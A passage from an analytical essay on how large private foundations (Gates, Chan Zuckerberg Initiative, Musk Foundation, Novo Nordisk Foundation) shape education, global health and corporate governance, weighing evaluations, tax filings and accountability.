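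The foundation tried the full approach in three school districts, in Florida, Pennsylvania and Tennessee, and in four groups of charter schools, which are publicly funded but privately run. The programme ran from 2009 to 2016 and cost $575 million, of which the foundation paid $212 million, or 37%. Most of the rest came from the districts, the charter groups and federal grants, so taxpayers paid more than the foundation did.

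The foundation hired the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to evaluate the programme. RAND's report, *Improving Teaching Effectiveness* (2018) by Brian Stecher and colleagues, compared the participating schools with similar ones in the same states. It found no dramatic improvement in test scores or graduation rates. It also found that low-income minority students, whom the programme was especially meant to help, did not consistently get better teachers.

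One reason is that the schools did little with the ratings. Principals rated nearly everyone well, and the schools dismissed only about 1% of teachers for poor performance. Washington, D.C., which dismissed low-rated teachers and gave large raises to top ones, got better results from a similar system that the Gates Foundation did not pay for. This suggests that the theory may be right but of little use to most districts, which can't or won't fire many people.

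In Hillsborough County, Florida, the risk fell on the public. The foundation promised the school district $100 million and paid about $80 million. The district had agreed to contribute a similar amount, but the cost of higher teacher pay kept growing after the grant ran down. The district dropped the programme in 2015 with its reserves badly depleted.

By the time RAND reported, the idea had spread across the country. In 2009 the federal government started Race to the Top, a $4.35 billion competition that gave states points for tying teachers' ratings to test scores. The foundation paid for consultants to help more than a dozen states write their applications. In *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (2021), Joshua Bleiberg and colleagues studied the reforms that 44 states and Washington, D.C., later made. On average, the reforms had no effect on test scores, and the data were good enough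 to rule out all but tiny gains.

### The Common Core

Race to the Top also rewarded states for adopting shared academic standards. In practice this meant the Common Core standards in English and mathematics, released in June 2010. Lyndsey Layton reported in the Washington Post in 2014 that the director of an association of state school chiefs and a standards campaigner had asked Gates in the summer of 2008 to pay for the project. The foundation spent more than $200 million on developing and promoting the standards, with grants to both national teachers' unions, the US Chamber of Commerce, and think tanks on the left and right. Forty-five states adopted the standards, most within months of publication.

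Gates told Layton that the foundation pays experts to develop ideas and that others decide whether to use them. His account is true but incomplete. State officials had asked for the money, but any who wanted independent advice in 2010 would have had trouble finding a well-known education group that the foundation did not fund. They also lacked the kind of trial that Reich's defence of foundations depends on, because most of the country adopted the standards before any school had tested them.

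The effect seems to have been close to zero. Mengli Song, Rui Yang and Michael Garet estimated in 2019 that new standards of this kind had slightly lowered scores in some grades and subjects. Other researchers have found small gains in mathematics. In 2016 Sue Desmond-Hellmann, then the foundation's chief executive, wrote that it had underestimated the support schools would need and had "missed an early opportunity to sufficiently engage educators".

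Parents and legislators did most of the work of correcting the foundation's school programmes. In 2014 they stopped inBloom, a $100 million system for storing students' data that the foundation had largely paid for, after New York's legislature barred the state from sharing data with it. In 2015 Congress barred the federal government from pushing states towards the Common Core or requiring them to rate teachers. Voters had no power over the foundation, but they could vote against officials who had adopted its ideas. That takes years, and students who went through the programmes in the meantime could not repeat their schooling.

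The foundation deserves credit for hiring competent evaluators and letting them publish embarrassing findings, which is what Fleishman wanted foundations to do. Its own directors and staff changed course when the results were poor. But the evidence on teacher ratings came nine years after the programme started. Each time, the same small group chose the next theory to try.

### How many lives the foundation has saved

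The foundation's record in health is much better, although its share of the credit is hard to work out. Gates writes in *My new deadline* that Gavi and the Global Fund have together saved more than 80 million lives. Gavi buys vaccines for poor countries, and the Global Fund pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. The foundation helped create both and pledged $750 million to start Gavi.

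Most of the 80 million comes from the Global Fund, which counts the full results of national health programmes in the countries it supports. Those countries' governments and other donors, especially the United States, also paid for the programmes.

The foundation's share of funding gives a rough estimate of how many of the lives saved can be credited to it. It has provided about a sixth of Gavi's funds and about 5% of the Global Fund's. If Gavi has saved some 18 million lives and the Global Fund 65 million, the foundation's share is about 3 million from each, or 6 million in all. This estimate is too high if the two organisations overstate their results, and too low if Gavi would not have existed, or would have started years later, without the foundation's pledge.

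There is independent evidence that Gavi works. *Has Gavi Lived Up to Its Promise?*, by Pascal Jaupart, Lizzie Dipple and Stefan Dercon (2019), compared countries that qualified for Gavi's help with those that did not, and estimated that Gavi raised coverage with a basic childhood vaccine by about 12 percentage points and reduced child deaths. Vaccines are among the best-proven treatments in medicine. Andrew Shattock and colleagues estimated in the Lancet in 2024 that vaccination had prevented 154 million deaths since 1974, though many of those deaths were prevented before the foundation existed.

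The World Health Organization estimates that efforts to control malaria prevented nearly 13 million deaths between 2000 and 2023. Bed nets were responsible for most of that progress in Africa, and the Global Fund and the US government paid for many of them. The foundation has concentrated more on research. It spent over $200 million on the first malaria vaccine, RTS,S, which reduced deaths among eligible young children by 13% in large trials of its use in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi.

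In 2022, a year after the WHO recommended the vaccine, the foundation said it would not pay directly for a wider rollout, because the vaccine was less effective than it had hoped and the money could do more elsewhere. The decision was defensible on cost, and Gavi paid for the rollout instead. But some scientists were dismayed, and African governments that wanted the vaccine had no way to appeal the decision.

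### Earmarked money at the WHO

The WHO has 194 member states, which elect its head and vote on its budget. Their fixed dues cover less than a fifth of its spending. The rest comes from voluntary contributions, most of which donors restrict to particular programmes.

Suppose the WHO's members approve $100 million for polio and $100 million for heart disease, and dues provide $15 million for each. If a donor then gives $85 million for polio and nobody gives to heart disease, the polio programme is fully funded and the heart disease programme has 15% of its budget. The funding is unequal even though the members voted for equal amounts and the donor never overruled them. Margaret Chan, who led the WHO from 2007 to 2017, told the New York Times in 2014 that her budget was "driven by what I call donor interests".

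The foundation gave the WHO about $830 million in the 2022–23 budget period, roughly a tenth of the WHO's income. Only the United States, with about $1.28 billion, and Germany, with about $856 million, gave more. A 2025 analysis in BMJ Global Health found that the foundation's grants to the WHO totaled about $5.5 billion between 2000 and 2024. More than 80% of this money was for infectious diseases, and well over half was for polio alone. Less than 1% was for conditions such as heart disease, cancer and diabetes, which cause about three-quarters of the world's deaths. The foundation also influences the WHO through Gavi, another of the WHO's largest donors. It funds Gavi and has a permanent seat on Gavi's board.

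The WHO's members voted to eradicate polio, the usual example of the Gates Foundation's influence, in 1988, 12 years before the foundation existed. Governments then failed to fund the work, and the foundation is paying for it. The foundation has influenced which of their many choices governments carry out. Mark Suzman, its chief executive, accepted in 2023 that a private charity should not be among the largest funders of global health bodies, and argued that governments should fix this by paying more.

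President Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization (WHO) in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. The WHO cut its main budget for 2026–27 to $4.2 billion, 21% below its original plan, and set out to eliminate nearly a quarter of its posts. If every other donor gave what it gave in 2022–23, the American exit alone would raise the Gates Foundation's share of the WHO's income from about 10.5% to 12.5%.

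Member states have started to address the dependence. They raised their dues by 20% for 2026–27, the second such increase, and aim for dues to cover half of the main budget by about 2030.

### The malaria memo and the map of grants

In late 2007 Arata Kochi, the head of the WHO's malaria programme, sent Chan a memo about the foundation. The New York Times published extracts the following February. Kochi complained that the foundation's money had turned many leading malaria scientists into a "cartel". Because their funding was linked, he wrote, each had an interest in defending the others' work, and the WHO was struggling to get independent reviews. He described the foundation's decision-making as closed and "accountable to none other than itself".

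Kochi's main example was a plan to give infants a preventive dose of a malaria drug at their routine vaccinations. He thought the evidence for the plan was weak, and that scientists with foundation grants had pressed the WHO hard to recommend it. The foundation replied that it encouraged outside review and did not hold its scientists captive.

Kochi was probably wrong about the science. A pooled analysis of trials, published in the Lancet in 2009, found that the treatment reduced malaria in the first year of life by about 30%, and the WHO recommended it in 2010. The foundation's influence was also limited, since for years Sierra Leone was the only country to adopt the treatment nationally. Even so, the US Institute of Medicine expert panel that judged the evidence sound in 2008 worked with a grant from the foundation. The panel may have been fair, but Kochi had complained that it was hard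 to find reviewers whom the foundation did not pay.

In *The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation's Grant-Making Programme for Global Health* (Lancet, 2009), David McCoy and colleagues examined 1,094 global health grants, worth $8.95 billion, that the foundation made between 1998 and 2007. Twenty organisations received 65% of the money. International bodies such as Gavi got 40%, and recipients in the United States got 82% of the rest, or about half of the total. Over a third of all the money was for research, mainly on new technologies such as vaccines.

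These figures show who first received the money, but an American charity may spend most of its grant in Malawi. They also predate many of the foundation's offices abroad. The pattern still matters, even if the patients are all in Africa, because whoever receives a grant hires the staff, designs the project and builds up expertise. In January 2026 the foundation created a division for its African and Indian offices, which it said would give those countries more say in its strategy, though the chair still has to agree to the budget.

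### The Oxford vaccine

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Oxford University said it would generally offer its COVID technologies to manufacturers on open, royalty-free terms. In April 2020, it instead gave the drug company AstraZeneca exclusive rights to its vaccine. In June, Gates said the foundation had told Oxford it needed to team up with a company. Critics of drug patents accused the foundation of restricting a vaccine that any competent factory could otherwise have made.

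The foundation answered that Oxford had never run huge international trials or made billions of doses, and needed a partner that could do both. AstraZeneca promised to make no profit during the pandemic and licensed the Serum Institute of India to supply poorer countries. The foundation put up $300 million so that Serum could start making COVID vaccines before regulators approved them. AstraZeneca and its partners supplied about 2.5 billion doses by the end of 2021, mostly at a few dollars each.

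Poor countries still had serious trouble getting vaccines. When India restricted exports in March 2021, during its own epidemic, Covax, the international vaccine-sharing scheme, lost its main supplier for months. South Africa paid $5.25 a dose for the AstraZeneca vaccine, more than twice the European Union's price, and could not make the company explain the difference.

It is unclear whether an open licence would have done better. A vaccine maker needs cell lines, equipment and trained people as well as permission. Moderna, an American vaccine company, said in October 2020 that it would not enforce its COVID patents during the pandemic, and no rival got a copy to market in the next year. Oxford could have combined an open licence with help for several manufacturers, but AstraZeneca did help manufacturers in several countries. The critics' best point is that a private foundation had more influence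 over the terms of the licence than the countries that would depend on the vaccine, although Oxford's research had relied heavily on public money.

Gates opposed a World Trade Organization waiver of COVID patents. The foundation switched to supporting a narrow waiver in May 2021, the day after the US government did.

### Displaced choices or neglected gaps

Critics say the foundation overrides public decisions, while defenders say it pays for what governments neglect. Four kinds of evidence can help distinguish the two.

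The first consideration is who asked for the project. After a meningitis epidemic killed about 25,000 people in Africa in 1996–97, African health ministers wanted a vaccine against the strain responsible, but drug companies saw no profit in one. The foundation gave $70 million in 2001 to develop it. The Serum Institute of India made it for less than 50 cents a dose, and that strain has almost disappeared from the countries that used it. The foundation does not seem to have overridden anyone's choice. The Common Core is a less clear case, because state officials asked for the money but teachers and parents did not know the new standards were coming.

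Governments can also show how much they want a policy by whether they keep it once the money or pressure stops. New York kept its small schools, and most states kept the Common Core, though often under another name. But the number of states that required test results in teachers' ratings fell from 43 in 2015 to 34 in 2019, after Congress left the decision to them, which suggests that many had never much wanted the requirement.

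A third sign of displacement is a fall in governments' own spending when outside money arrives. Chunling Lu and colleagues estimated in the Lancet in 2010 that governments in poor countries cut their own health spending by at least 43 cents for each dollar of health aid they received. Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid (2012) found that the effect disappeared when they removed a few unusual observations. Both studies cover aid from all donors, so they provide little evidence about the foundation in particular.

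Rich countries have recently cut tens of billions of dollars in aid, and more children almost certainly died in 2025 than in 2024, the first such rise this century, according to the Gates Foundation's *The road to 2045* (2026). Devex reports that Gavi fell about $3 billion short of its funding target for 2026 to 2030 and has limited some of its support for malaria vaccines. The foundation never had enough money to replace governments in global health, and Gates says that no charity could fill the gap. Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, told Semafor that its influence has never been greater, but for the wrong reason (Edgecliffe-Johnson, *How the Gates Foundation's CEO plans to shape its last 20 years*, 2026).

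The best evidence of whether the foundation has changed public priorities would be how public bodies spend money that nobody has earmarked, and the WHO's rising dues should soon provide some of that evidence. If member states use the new money to maintain work on polio and vaccines when donors cut back, the foundation has mostly been funding what they wanted. If they spend it on heart disease and basic clinics instead, the foundation's gifts had been diverting the WHO from its members' priorities for more than twenty years.

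## Zuckerberg and Musk: founders who keep personal control

Bill Gates chairs a board whose other members can outvote him, and his foundation has a large professional staff. Mark Zuckerberg, the co-founder of Facebook (now Meta), and Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, have fewer people who could say no to them. Zuckerberg and his wife, the paediatrician Priscilla Chan, organise their giving through a company they own. Musk has a private foundation whose two other directors work for his family office.

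### The gift to Newark's schools

In September 2010 Zuckerberg announced on Oprah Winfrey's television show that he would give $100 million to improve the public schools of Newark, New Jersey, a poor city where he had no connections. Other donors matched the gift. New Jersey had taken over the school district in 1995, so the governor, Chris Christie, and the mayor, Cory Booker, did not need the local school board's approval for their plans to close weak schools, expand charter schools and reward good teachers. Dale Russakoff reports in *The Prize* (2015) that residents learned about the gift from television, and that consultants received more than $20 million. About $31 million went to back pay, which the teachers' union demanded before it would accept a new contract.

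*School District Reform in Newark* (2017), by Mark Chin, Thomas Kane and colleagues, measured the results of the reforms by comparing the yearly progress of Newark's students with that of similar students elsewhere in New Jersey. Progress fell at first, perhaps because of the disruption. By the fifth year, students were making significantly more progress in English than before the reforms, but about the same in mathematics. Roughly 62% of the gain in English came from students moving to better schools, including charters, and the rest from improvement within schools.

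The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative paid for this study. New Jersey also introduced a new state test just as the gains appeared, so part of the improvement may be due to the test. A gain in one subject is a modest return on $200 million, but it is better than the complete failure some critics described.

Newark's voters could not remove Zuckerberg, but in 2014 they elected a mayor, Ras Baraka, who had campaigned against the reforms. The superintendent resigned the next year, and the state returned the schools to local control in 2018. Zuckerberg and Chan made their next large gift to schools in the San Francisco Bay Area, where they lived, and promised to listen more to the people affected.

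### A pledge that the donors control

In December 2015 Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan published a letter to their newborn daughter in which they promised to give away 99% of their Facebook shares, then worth about $45 billion, during their lives. They wrote that their mission was to "advance human potential and promote equality" for the next generation of children. To carry it out, they set up the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI) as an LLC.

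Facebook told its shareholders that Zuckerberg would control the votes of any shares the LLC held and decide when to sell them. He also planned to sell or give away no more than $1 billion of stock a year for the first three years. Under the business holdings rule, a private foundation could have kept only 2% of Facebook's voting stock, because Zuckerberg had most of the votes at the company. The LLC could keep all the shares it received, and it had no payout requirement and did not have to file a public tax return.

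The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI) could also make investments and back political campaigns that a private foundation can't, or can only with difficulty. In 2016 it helped lead a $50 million investment in Byju's, an Indian online tutoring company that has since become insolvent. In 2020 it backed an unsuccessful campaign to raise California's property taxes on large businesses. A private foundation would have owed a penalty tax on the campaign spending.

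Zuckerberg pointed out that he got no tax deduction for moving shares into the LLC. This is a fair defence against the charge that he was using CZI to avoid tax, and it weakens the public's claim to a say over money that has not yet reached a charity. But Chan and Zuckerberg also use a private foundation and a donor-advised fund, and gifts to those are tax-deductible. CZI publishes a list of its grants voluntarily and could stop at any time. Outsiders cannot use the list to work out how much of the promised 99% remains.

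### From schools and immigration to biology

The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI) funded a broad range of causes in its early years. It paid for software that let school students work at their own pace, and in 2019 it helped start a fund that aimed to raise $500 million for affordable housing in the Bay Area. In December 2020 it promised $500 million over five years for racial equity. The next month it promised $100 million over three years to FWD.us, an immigration reform group that Zuckerberg had co-founded.

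Most of this work has ended. CZI cut dozens of jobs from its education team in 2023. In February 2025 it closed its internal diversity programme and stopped funding social advocacy, a few weeks after assuring employees that its commitment to diversity would not change. It also ended its housing grants and its support for FWD.us that year.

The Primary School in East Palo Alto, California, shows how such a change can affect a recipient. Chan co-founded it to combine free schooling with health care for poor families. CZI gave it more than $125 million over a decade, then stopped funding it. The school was due to close after the 2025–26 school year, and its roughly 540 students were to move to local public schools, according to the Free Press Journal's *Mark Zuckerberg & Priscilla Chan-Backed 'Unique School' Shuts Down After A Decade*.

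CZI gave families about a year's notice and promised $50 million over five years to the communities the school had served, which is more than many funders do. But parents had nobody to vote against and no right to a hearing, and the school had relied so heavily on CZI that it could not continue without it.

Meanwhile, Chan and Zuckerberg gave more to science. In 2016 they promised $3 billion over ten years towards curing, preventing or managing all diseases by the end of the century. Part of it paid for the first Biohub, a nonprofit research institute in San Francisco. In November 2025 they made Biohub the main focus of their giving, with plans to use AI to build computer models of human cells.

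Biohub announced in October 2026 that it and its partners were committing $1.8 billion to produce open biological data for training such models. According to Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026), the US Department of Energy will invest more than $500 million over five years. Google DeepMind, its sister company Isomorphic Labs, and Meta will together invest $300 million. The National Institutes of Health will contribute data that cost the government more than $500 million to create. If the $1.8 billion includes what the government already spent on that data, Biohub and any other partners will provide at most about $500 million.

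An unelected couple have therefore helped decide how a federal agency will spend half a billion dollars. This is fairly good evidence that they influence public priorities, although the Department of Energy may have wanted to pay for this kind of research anyway. Officials were free to refuse, and outside scientists will be able to use the data. The companies also have their own reasons to take part. In *Meta, Google DeepMind and the US back Biohub’s $1.8bn AI biology push*, Constantin (2026) quotes Biohub's Alex Rives as saying that "we have to have some incentive for commercial players".

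Science was one of CZI's purposes from the start, so the couple have narrowed their mission more than replaced it. They may also do more good in biology than they did in schools. But CZI has dropped most of its work on equality, which was half of the mission in the 2015 letter. The change was legal, and no law required CZI to explain it.

### The Musk Foundation's tax returns

Outsiders know much more about the Musk Foundation. Tronco's *Elon Musk spends about an hour a week on his $16 billion* (2026) reports that it is one of the largest private foundations in the United States, with about $16 billion in assets at the end of 2025. Its website is only 33 words long, according to The Economist's *La falsa beneficenza di Elon Musk* (2026), but its annual tax returns are far more informative.

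The Musk Foundation's Form 990-PF for 2024 shows no employees. Musk and Jared Birchall, who heads his family office, each reported working one hour a week. The third director, Matilda Simon, reported six minutes a week. Their reported time adds up to about 109 hours for the year, during which the foundation gave away $474 million.

Most of the wealth of Musk's foundation came from gifts of Tesla shares. *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (Alexander, 2022) reported that the unnamed recipient of $5.7 billion of stock from Musk in 2021 was his own foundation. Musk had received about $25 billion of shares from a bonus plan that year. Few founders have enough income to use a tax deduction as large as this gift's, but Musk did. *Elon Musk Has a Giant Charity. Its Money Stays Close to Home*, a New York Times investigation by Fahrenthold and Mac from March 2024, reported that tax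 experts thought the gift could have saved him more than $2 billion.

In 2020, before the big gifts, the Musk Foundation met its $18.4 million payout requirement partly by counting excess payments from earlier years, according to that year's *Form 990-PF*. It fell $41 million short in 2021 and has been behind ever since.

| Year | Required for that year | Paid | Part used for the previous year's shortfall | Shortfall carried forward |
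|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $353 million | $160 million | $41 million | $234 million |
| 2023 | $424 million | $237 million | $234 million | $422 million |
| 2024 | $446 million | $474 million | $422 million | $394 million |

The figures for 2022 come from Fahrenthold and Mac's article, and the others from the foundation's returns. Nearly nine-tenths of the $474 million that the foundation paid in 2024 went to meet its required payout for 2023, so the total is less generous than it looks.

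None of this broke the payout rule, because the foundation cleared each shortfall within the extra year the law allows. But the Musk Foundation's *Form 990-PF* for 2023 shows that it cleared the 2022 shortfall by only $2.2 million. Its 2023 payments included $25 million to Fidelity Charitable, a sponsor of donor-advised funds, and the return confirms that the foundation had paid money into a fund that it or an insider could advise. Without the $25 million, the foundation would have fallen about $23 million short at the deadline and owed a penalty of nearly $7 million.

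In 2025 the foundation gave nearly $400 million, roughly what it needed to clear its 2024 shortfall. Its requirement for 2025 was probably well over $500 million, because Tesla's shares had risen so much, and it had until the end of 2026 to distribute that amount. A foundation can stay a year behind indefinitely if it makes up each year's shortfall by the end of the next.

### Grants close to Musk

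Most of the money has gone to a Texas charity called The Foundation, which Musk set up to run a school for science, technology, engineering and mathematics near Austin and perhaps later a university. It received $137 million in 2023 (58% of the Musk Foundation's giving), $370 million in 2024 (78%) and more than $310 million in 2025 (over three-quarters). The two charities use the same post office box. The Economist could not establish what exactly The Foundation does with all the money.

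A grant to a charity that the foundation or its insiders control generally does not count towards the payout requirement. Birchall is an insider because he is a director of the Musk Foundation. Fahrenthold and Mac found that, as of early 2024, he ran The Foundation with two leaders of Musk's accounting firm. Working for Musk doesn't in itself make those two insiders under the tax code, so The Foundation may well count as independent.

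If the 2023 grants to The Foundation had not counted toward the 2022 requirement, about $135 million of it would have remained unpaid, and the first penalty would have been about $40 million. The returns count these grants in full, and no authority appears to have publicly challenged this.

Some smaller grants from Musk's foundation helped his businesses. In March 2021, a SpaceX rocket exploded in Cameron County, Texas, and scattered debris over the area. Eighty-two minutes later, Musk promised $20 million to the county's schools and $10 million to the city of Brownsville, which his foundation paid instead of SpaceX. Days earlier, he had complained to the county's top elected official about slow permits, and the official had asked SpaceX to do more for the community.

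The foundation also gave $55 million to a children's hospital so that Jared Isaacman, who had chartered a SpaceX flight, could meet his fundraising target. A few months later, Isaacman announced that he would buy three more flights. Legal experts told Fahrenthold and Mac that the gift did not seem illegal, since no money went to Musk or his customer. Kathleen Enright, head of the Council on Foundations, thought Musk should have stepped aside and let the other directors decide. "It's not his checkbook," she said. But the other directors were his employees, so they probably would not have decided differently.

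About half of the foundation's donations in 2021 and 2022 had some link to Musk, his employees or his companies. The other half included some ambitious grants, such as $112 million to the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs competitions for inventors, to fund prizes for removing carbon dioxide from the air and oceans. Musk's foundation had earlier given $10 million to OpenAI, which he later sued.

The foundation's website lists space exploration and AI safety among its causes. No grant on the 2023 or 2024 returns has either as its stated purpose, although the donor-advised fund could have supported them without the public knowing.

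### Disclosure without anyone to act on it

CZI's legal form required it to disclose very little, and it used its freedom to abandon whole fields. The Musk Foundation has to disclose its directors' hours, its holdings and every grant. Its 2024 return, for example, records that a German Red Cross branch had spent $468,237 of a $1.13 million grant for disaster relief. Yet after years of such disclosure, the same three people are still in charge, and the foundation has reported no penalty for falling behind.

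In March 2024, a New York Times investigation criticised the Musk Foundation for giving money to organisations close to Musk. The share of its grants going to The Foundation then rose from 58% to 78%. The school may have needed the money then, so this is only a rough test of the effect of publicity, but there is no sign that the criticism led the Musk Foundation to give more widely.

The payout rule seems to have worked better. The foundation's total giving almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, and it paid enough each year to avoid the penalty, once only narrowly. This suggests that the foundation responds to a fixed deadline backed by a tax, but the rule has no such effect on the choice of recipients.

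Several parties could act on the information. The IRS could examine whether The Foundation is really independent. The Musk Foundation sends a copy of its return to the attorney general of Texas, who could investigate whether its directors are putting its charitable purposes first. Birchall and Simon could outvote Musk, at some risk to their jobs. Journalists and Texans who think the money should go elsewhere can do none of these things.

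Disclosure can be useful even when nobody acts on it immediately. The 1969 law depended on evidence that Patman and the Treasury had spent years collecting. Congress could use the Musk Foundation's returns in the same way to shorten the extra year or restrict transfers to donor-advised funds. Writing rules for LLCs would be harder because Congress would first have to find out what they do.

### Whether living donors correct themselves

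People who defend founders' control say that a living donor has a reputation to protect and can fix a mistake in an afternoon that might take a board of trustees years. Zuckerberg changed his approach after Newark without needing anyone's permission. Musk promised $30 million within an hour and a half of the rocket explosion, faster than a foundation with a grants committee could have.

There are also reasonable arguments for keeping a low profile. Kat Rosqueta of CHIP, a philanthropy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that charities waste a lot of effort chasing money they won't get, and that a quiet funder attracts fewer unsuitable proposals. According to The Economist, some of Musk's recipients compare his relaxed style with that of MacKenzie Scott, who is known for attaching few conditions to her gifts. That should count in his favour with anyone who shares Saunders-Hastings's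 worries about overbearing donors. But not everyone had that experience. A friend of Musk's who handled the Texas gifts questioned officials in Brownsville about the colour of their Christmas lights.

Changing course quickly is valuable only if the donor has good reasons. CZI said it ended its diversity work because of a changing legal and regulatory climate, a month after President Trump had ordered agencies to look for foundations to investigate over such programmes. It did not cite evidence that the grants had failed. The Gates Foundation was slower to abandon its teacher ratings, but it published an evaluation that other funders could learn from. When CZI changes course, most of the harm falls on schools and charities that planned around its money.

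Reputation is also an unreliable check because donors choose whose opinion matters to them. A founder who worries about the White House's opinion may drop grants that earlier admirers praised. Musk has long said that his companies do more for humanity than charity could, so bad press about his foundation may not trouble him much. In 2021 he offered to sell Tesla stock and give the UN World Food Programme $6 billion if it could explain how it would spend the money. The agency sent a plan but received no money.

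Musk says it is "very difficult" to give money away in a way that really does good (Fortune, 2025). In 2012 he signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth. His foundation gave away about 0.05% of his fortune in 2025. In July 2026, a Nobel-winning economist challenged him to donate his entire $1 trillion fortune by 2036, and he replied, "I am actually going to do something along these lines" (Lake, 2026). That statement is not legally enforceable.

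## The Novo Nordisk Foundation: a charity that controls a company

The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which dates from 1924, controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the diabetes drug Ozempic and the weight-loss drug Wegovy. No living founder controls the foundation, whereas Zuckerberg and Musk each run a company and decide how to give away the wealth it has made. A foundation that owns or controls an operating company is called an enterprise foundation. In the United States, the limit on business holdings would normally stop a private foundation from doing this.

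### How 28% of the shares carries 77% of the votes

The foundation owns all of Novo Holdings, an investment company. Novo Holdings has 28.1% of Novo Nordisk's shares and 77.3% of the votes, according to its *Annual Results 2025*. Its share of the votes is larger because it owns all the A shares, which have ten votes each, while B shares have one, according to Novo Holdings' *The Novo Group*.

Out of every 100 shares in Novo Nordisk, about 24 are A shares, with ten votes each, and 76 are B shares, with one vote each. Novo Holdings has all 24 A shares and about four of the B shares, which gives it 244 of the 316 votes. It would win an ordinary vote even if every other shareholder opposed it.

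Novo Holdings managed assets of DKK 694 billion (€93 billion) at the end of 2025, according to its *Investing to benefit people and the planet*. The foundation awarded DKK 11.8 billion (€1.6 billion) in grants that year, according to its *DKK 11.8 billion (€1.6 billion) awarded to benefit people and the planet*. That is about 1.7% of the assets, and the American payout rule would have required nearly three times as much.

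### What Danish law requires

A Danish foundation has no owner. Founders who hand over assets cannot take them back, and the board must act only in the foundation's interest. An enterprise foundation does not legally exist until the Danish Business Authority, a government agency, has checked its charter and registered it. *Denmark Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe 2024* (Ørberg, Lilja and Hansen, 2024) describes the rules that apply after registration.

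The board needs at least three members, and the founder and the founder's family may not hold a majority. According to Eldar and Ørberg, the authority in practice wants between a third and a half of the members to be independent of the founder. These limits on the founder's influence matter little once the founders are long dead.

A national governance code goes further and recommends that at least a third of all board members be independent. A foundation can depart from the code if it explains why. The authority may ask about a poor explanation, but there is no automatic penalty, according to *Recommendations on Professional Foundations Management*, a guide by the law firm HjulmandKaptain. *Justerede anbefalinger for god fondsledelse 2025*, a commentary on the code, reports that overall compliance was 85% in 2024.

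Each year a foundation must spend its income on its stated purposes, though it may keep a reasonable amount to strengthen its finances. The law sets no percentage. Parliament tightened the rules in 1984, after a survey found that 64.4% of enterprise foundations had distributed nothing in 1982. Eldar and Ørberg describe a later case in which a foundation owned all of a profitable company but received only 6% of the company's surplus, and spent just half of that on its purposes. The foundation said the company needed the money for investment. The authority disagreed and told the foundation to use its power as a shareholder to get more.

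The board also needs the authority's approval to change the foundation's purpose. Most Danish legal scholars think the authority should agree only if the old purpose has become impossible or clearly inappropriate. This protects against mission drift when the purpose is specific, but a board can still reinterpret a vague purpose, as the Ford Foundation's trustees did.

If a board breaks the law or its charter, the authority can order it to comply. It can also remove members, appoint new ones and go to court. Board members may have to pay fines for grants that fall outside the charter. The founder, or someone to whom the charter gives a special interest, can also sue, but the people a foundation is meant to help generally cannot.

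These powers are stronger than any the IRS has, and one agency holds them all. But the agency is not allowed to overrule a company's business decisions. Like the IRS, it can punish a foundation for breaking rules but has little power over one that makes lawful mistakes.

### Whether foundation-owned companies do better

Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has spent much of his career studying how companies perform when their main owner is a foundation. Thomsen and Caspar Rose found in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004) that listed Danish foundation-owned companies did no worse than others. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen and three colleagues found that foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer. Supporters of the model often cite the finding from this research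 that about 60% of foundation-owned companies last 40 years, compared with about 10% of others.

Most of that gap probably has little to do with foundations. Founders rarely set up a foundation to hold a failing company, so a typical company has already survived its riskiest years by the time a foundation gets it. Many charters also discourage a sale, which keeps the company independent whether or not that is good for it. The results on profits are more informative, but a company with a famous brand or valuable patents might have done just as well under other owners.

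The company's survival is a poor measure of the charity's success. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, once owned the drug company Wellcome. Its trustees struggled to reconcile the company's need for investment with the charity's need for income, and they sold the last of their shares to a rival, Glaxo, in 1995. The company disappeared, but the trust is now one of the largest charities in Europe.

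By contrast, when Novo Nordisk considered mergers with several competitors in the 1990s and 2000s, the Novo Nordisk Foundation refused to give up control unless a sale would clearly leave it much better off. The company kept developing a type of diabetes drug that several rivals had abandoned, and this work led to Ozempic and Wegovy. Eldar and Ørberg credit the foundation's refusal to sell for this success. The refusal did make it possible, but one success is weak evidence that foundations are better at choosing research projects.

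Henry Hansmann and Thomsen also reported in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021) that Danish companies did better when they were more distant from the foundation, for example when the two had separate boards. This finding is relevant to what happened in 2025, though the cause could run the other way, because a foundation may leave a successful company alone and step in at one that is in trouble.

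### The 2025 boardroom conflict

Novo Nordisk dismissed its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, in May 2025 over concerns that it was losing its early lead in weight-loss drugs, according to Jacobsen (2025), in *Novo Nordisk Chair Helge Lund and six other board members*. Mike Doustdar succeeded him. The foundation then also wanted to replace much of the board. The board offered to add a few people with new skills while keeping some continuity, according to Novo Nordisk (2025), but the foundation insisted on a bigger change.

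On 21 October, chair Helge Lund, the vice chair and five independent directors announced that they would leave the board. The only shareholder-elected director who remained was the chief executive of Novo Holdings. Four employee representatives also stayed.

Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair and a former chief executive of the company, became the company's chair on 14 November while remaining chair of the foundation. The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) said he would serve for two to three years, help the new managers restore growth and find a long-term successor. According to Novo Holdings, he gave up a third post, as its chair, to Lars Green, who also sits on the foundation's board.

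The foundation justified the change as good for the company and its shareholders. This is a legitimate aim under its charter, which lists providing a stable basis for the companies' business as one of the foundation's purposes. The foundation also had its own money at stake. Novo Holdings' assets shrank by 34% in 2025, from DKK 1.06 trillion, mainly because Novo Nordisk's shares fell (Fierce Biotech, *Novo Holdings sees assets shrink by a 3rd*, 2026).

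But the charity was not short of money. In 2025 Novo Holdings received DKK 15.4 billion from the companies it controls, more than the foundation awarded in grants. Those grants had also risen, from about DKK 10 billion in 2024. The foundation therefore used its votes mainly to help the company. Its charitable work will benefit later if the company recovers.

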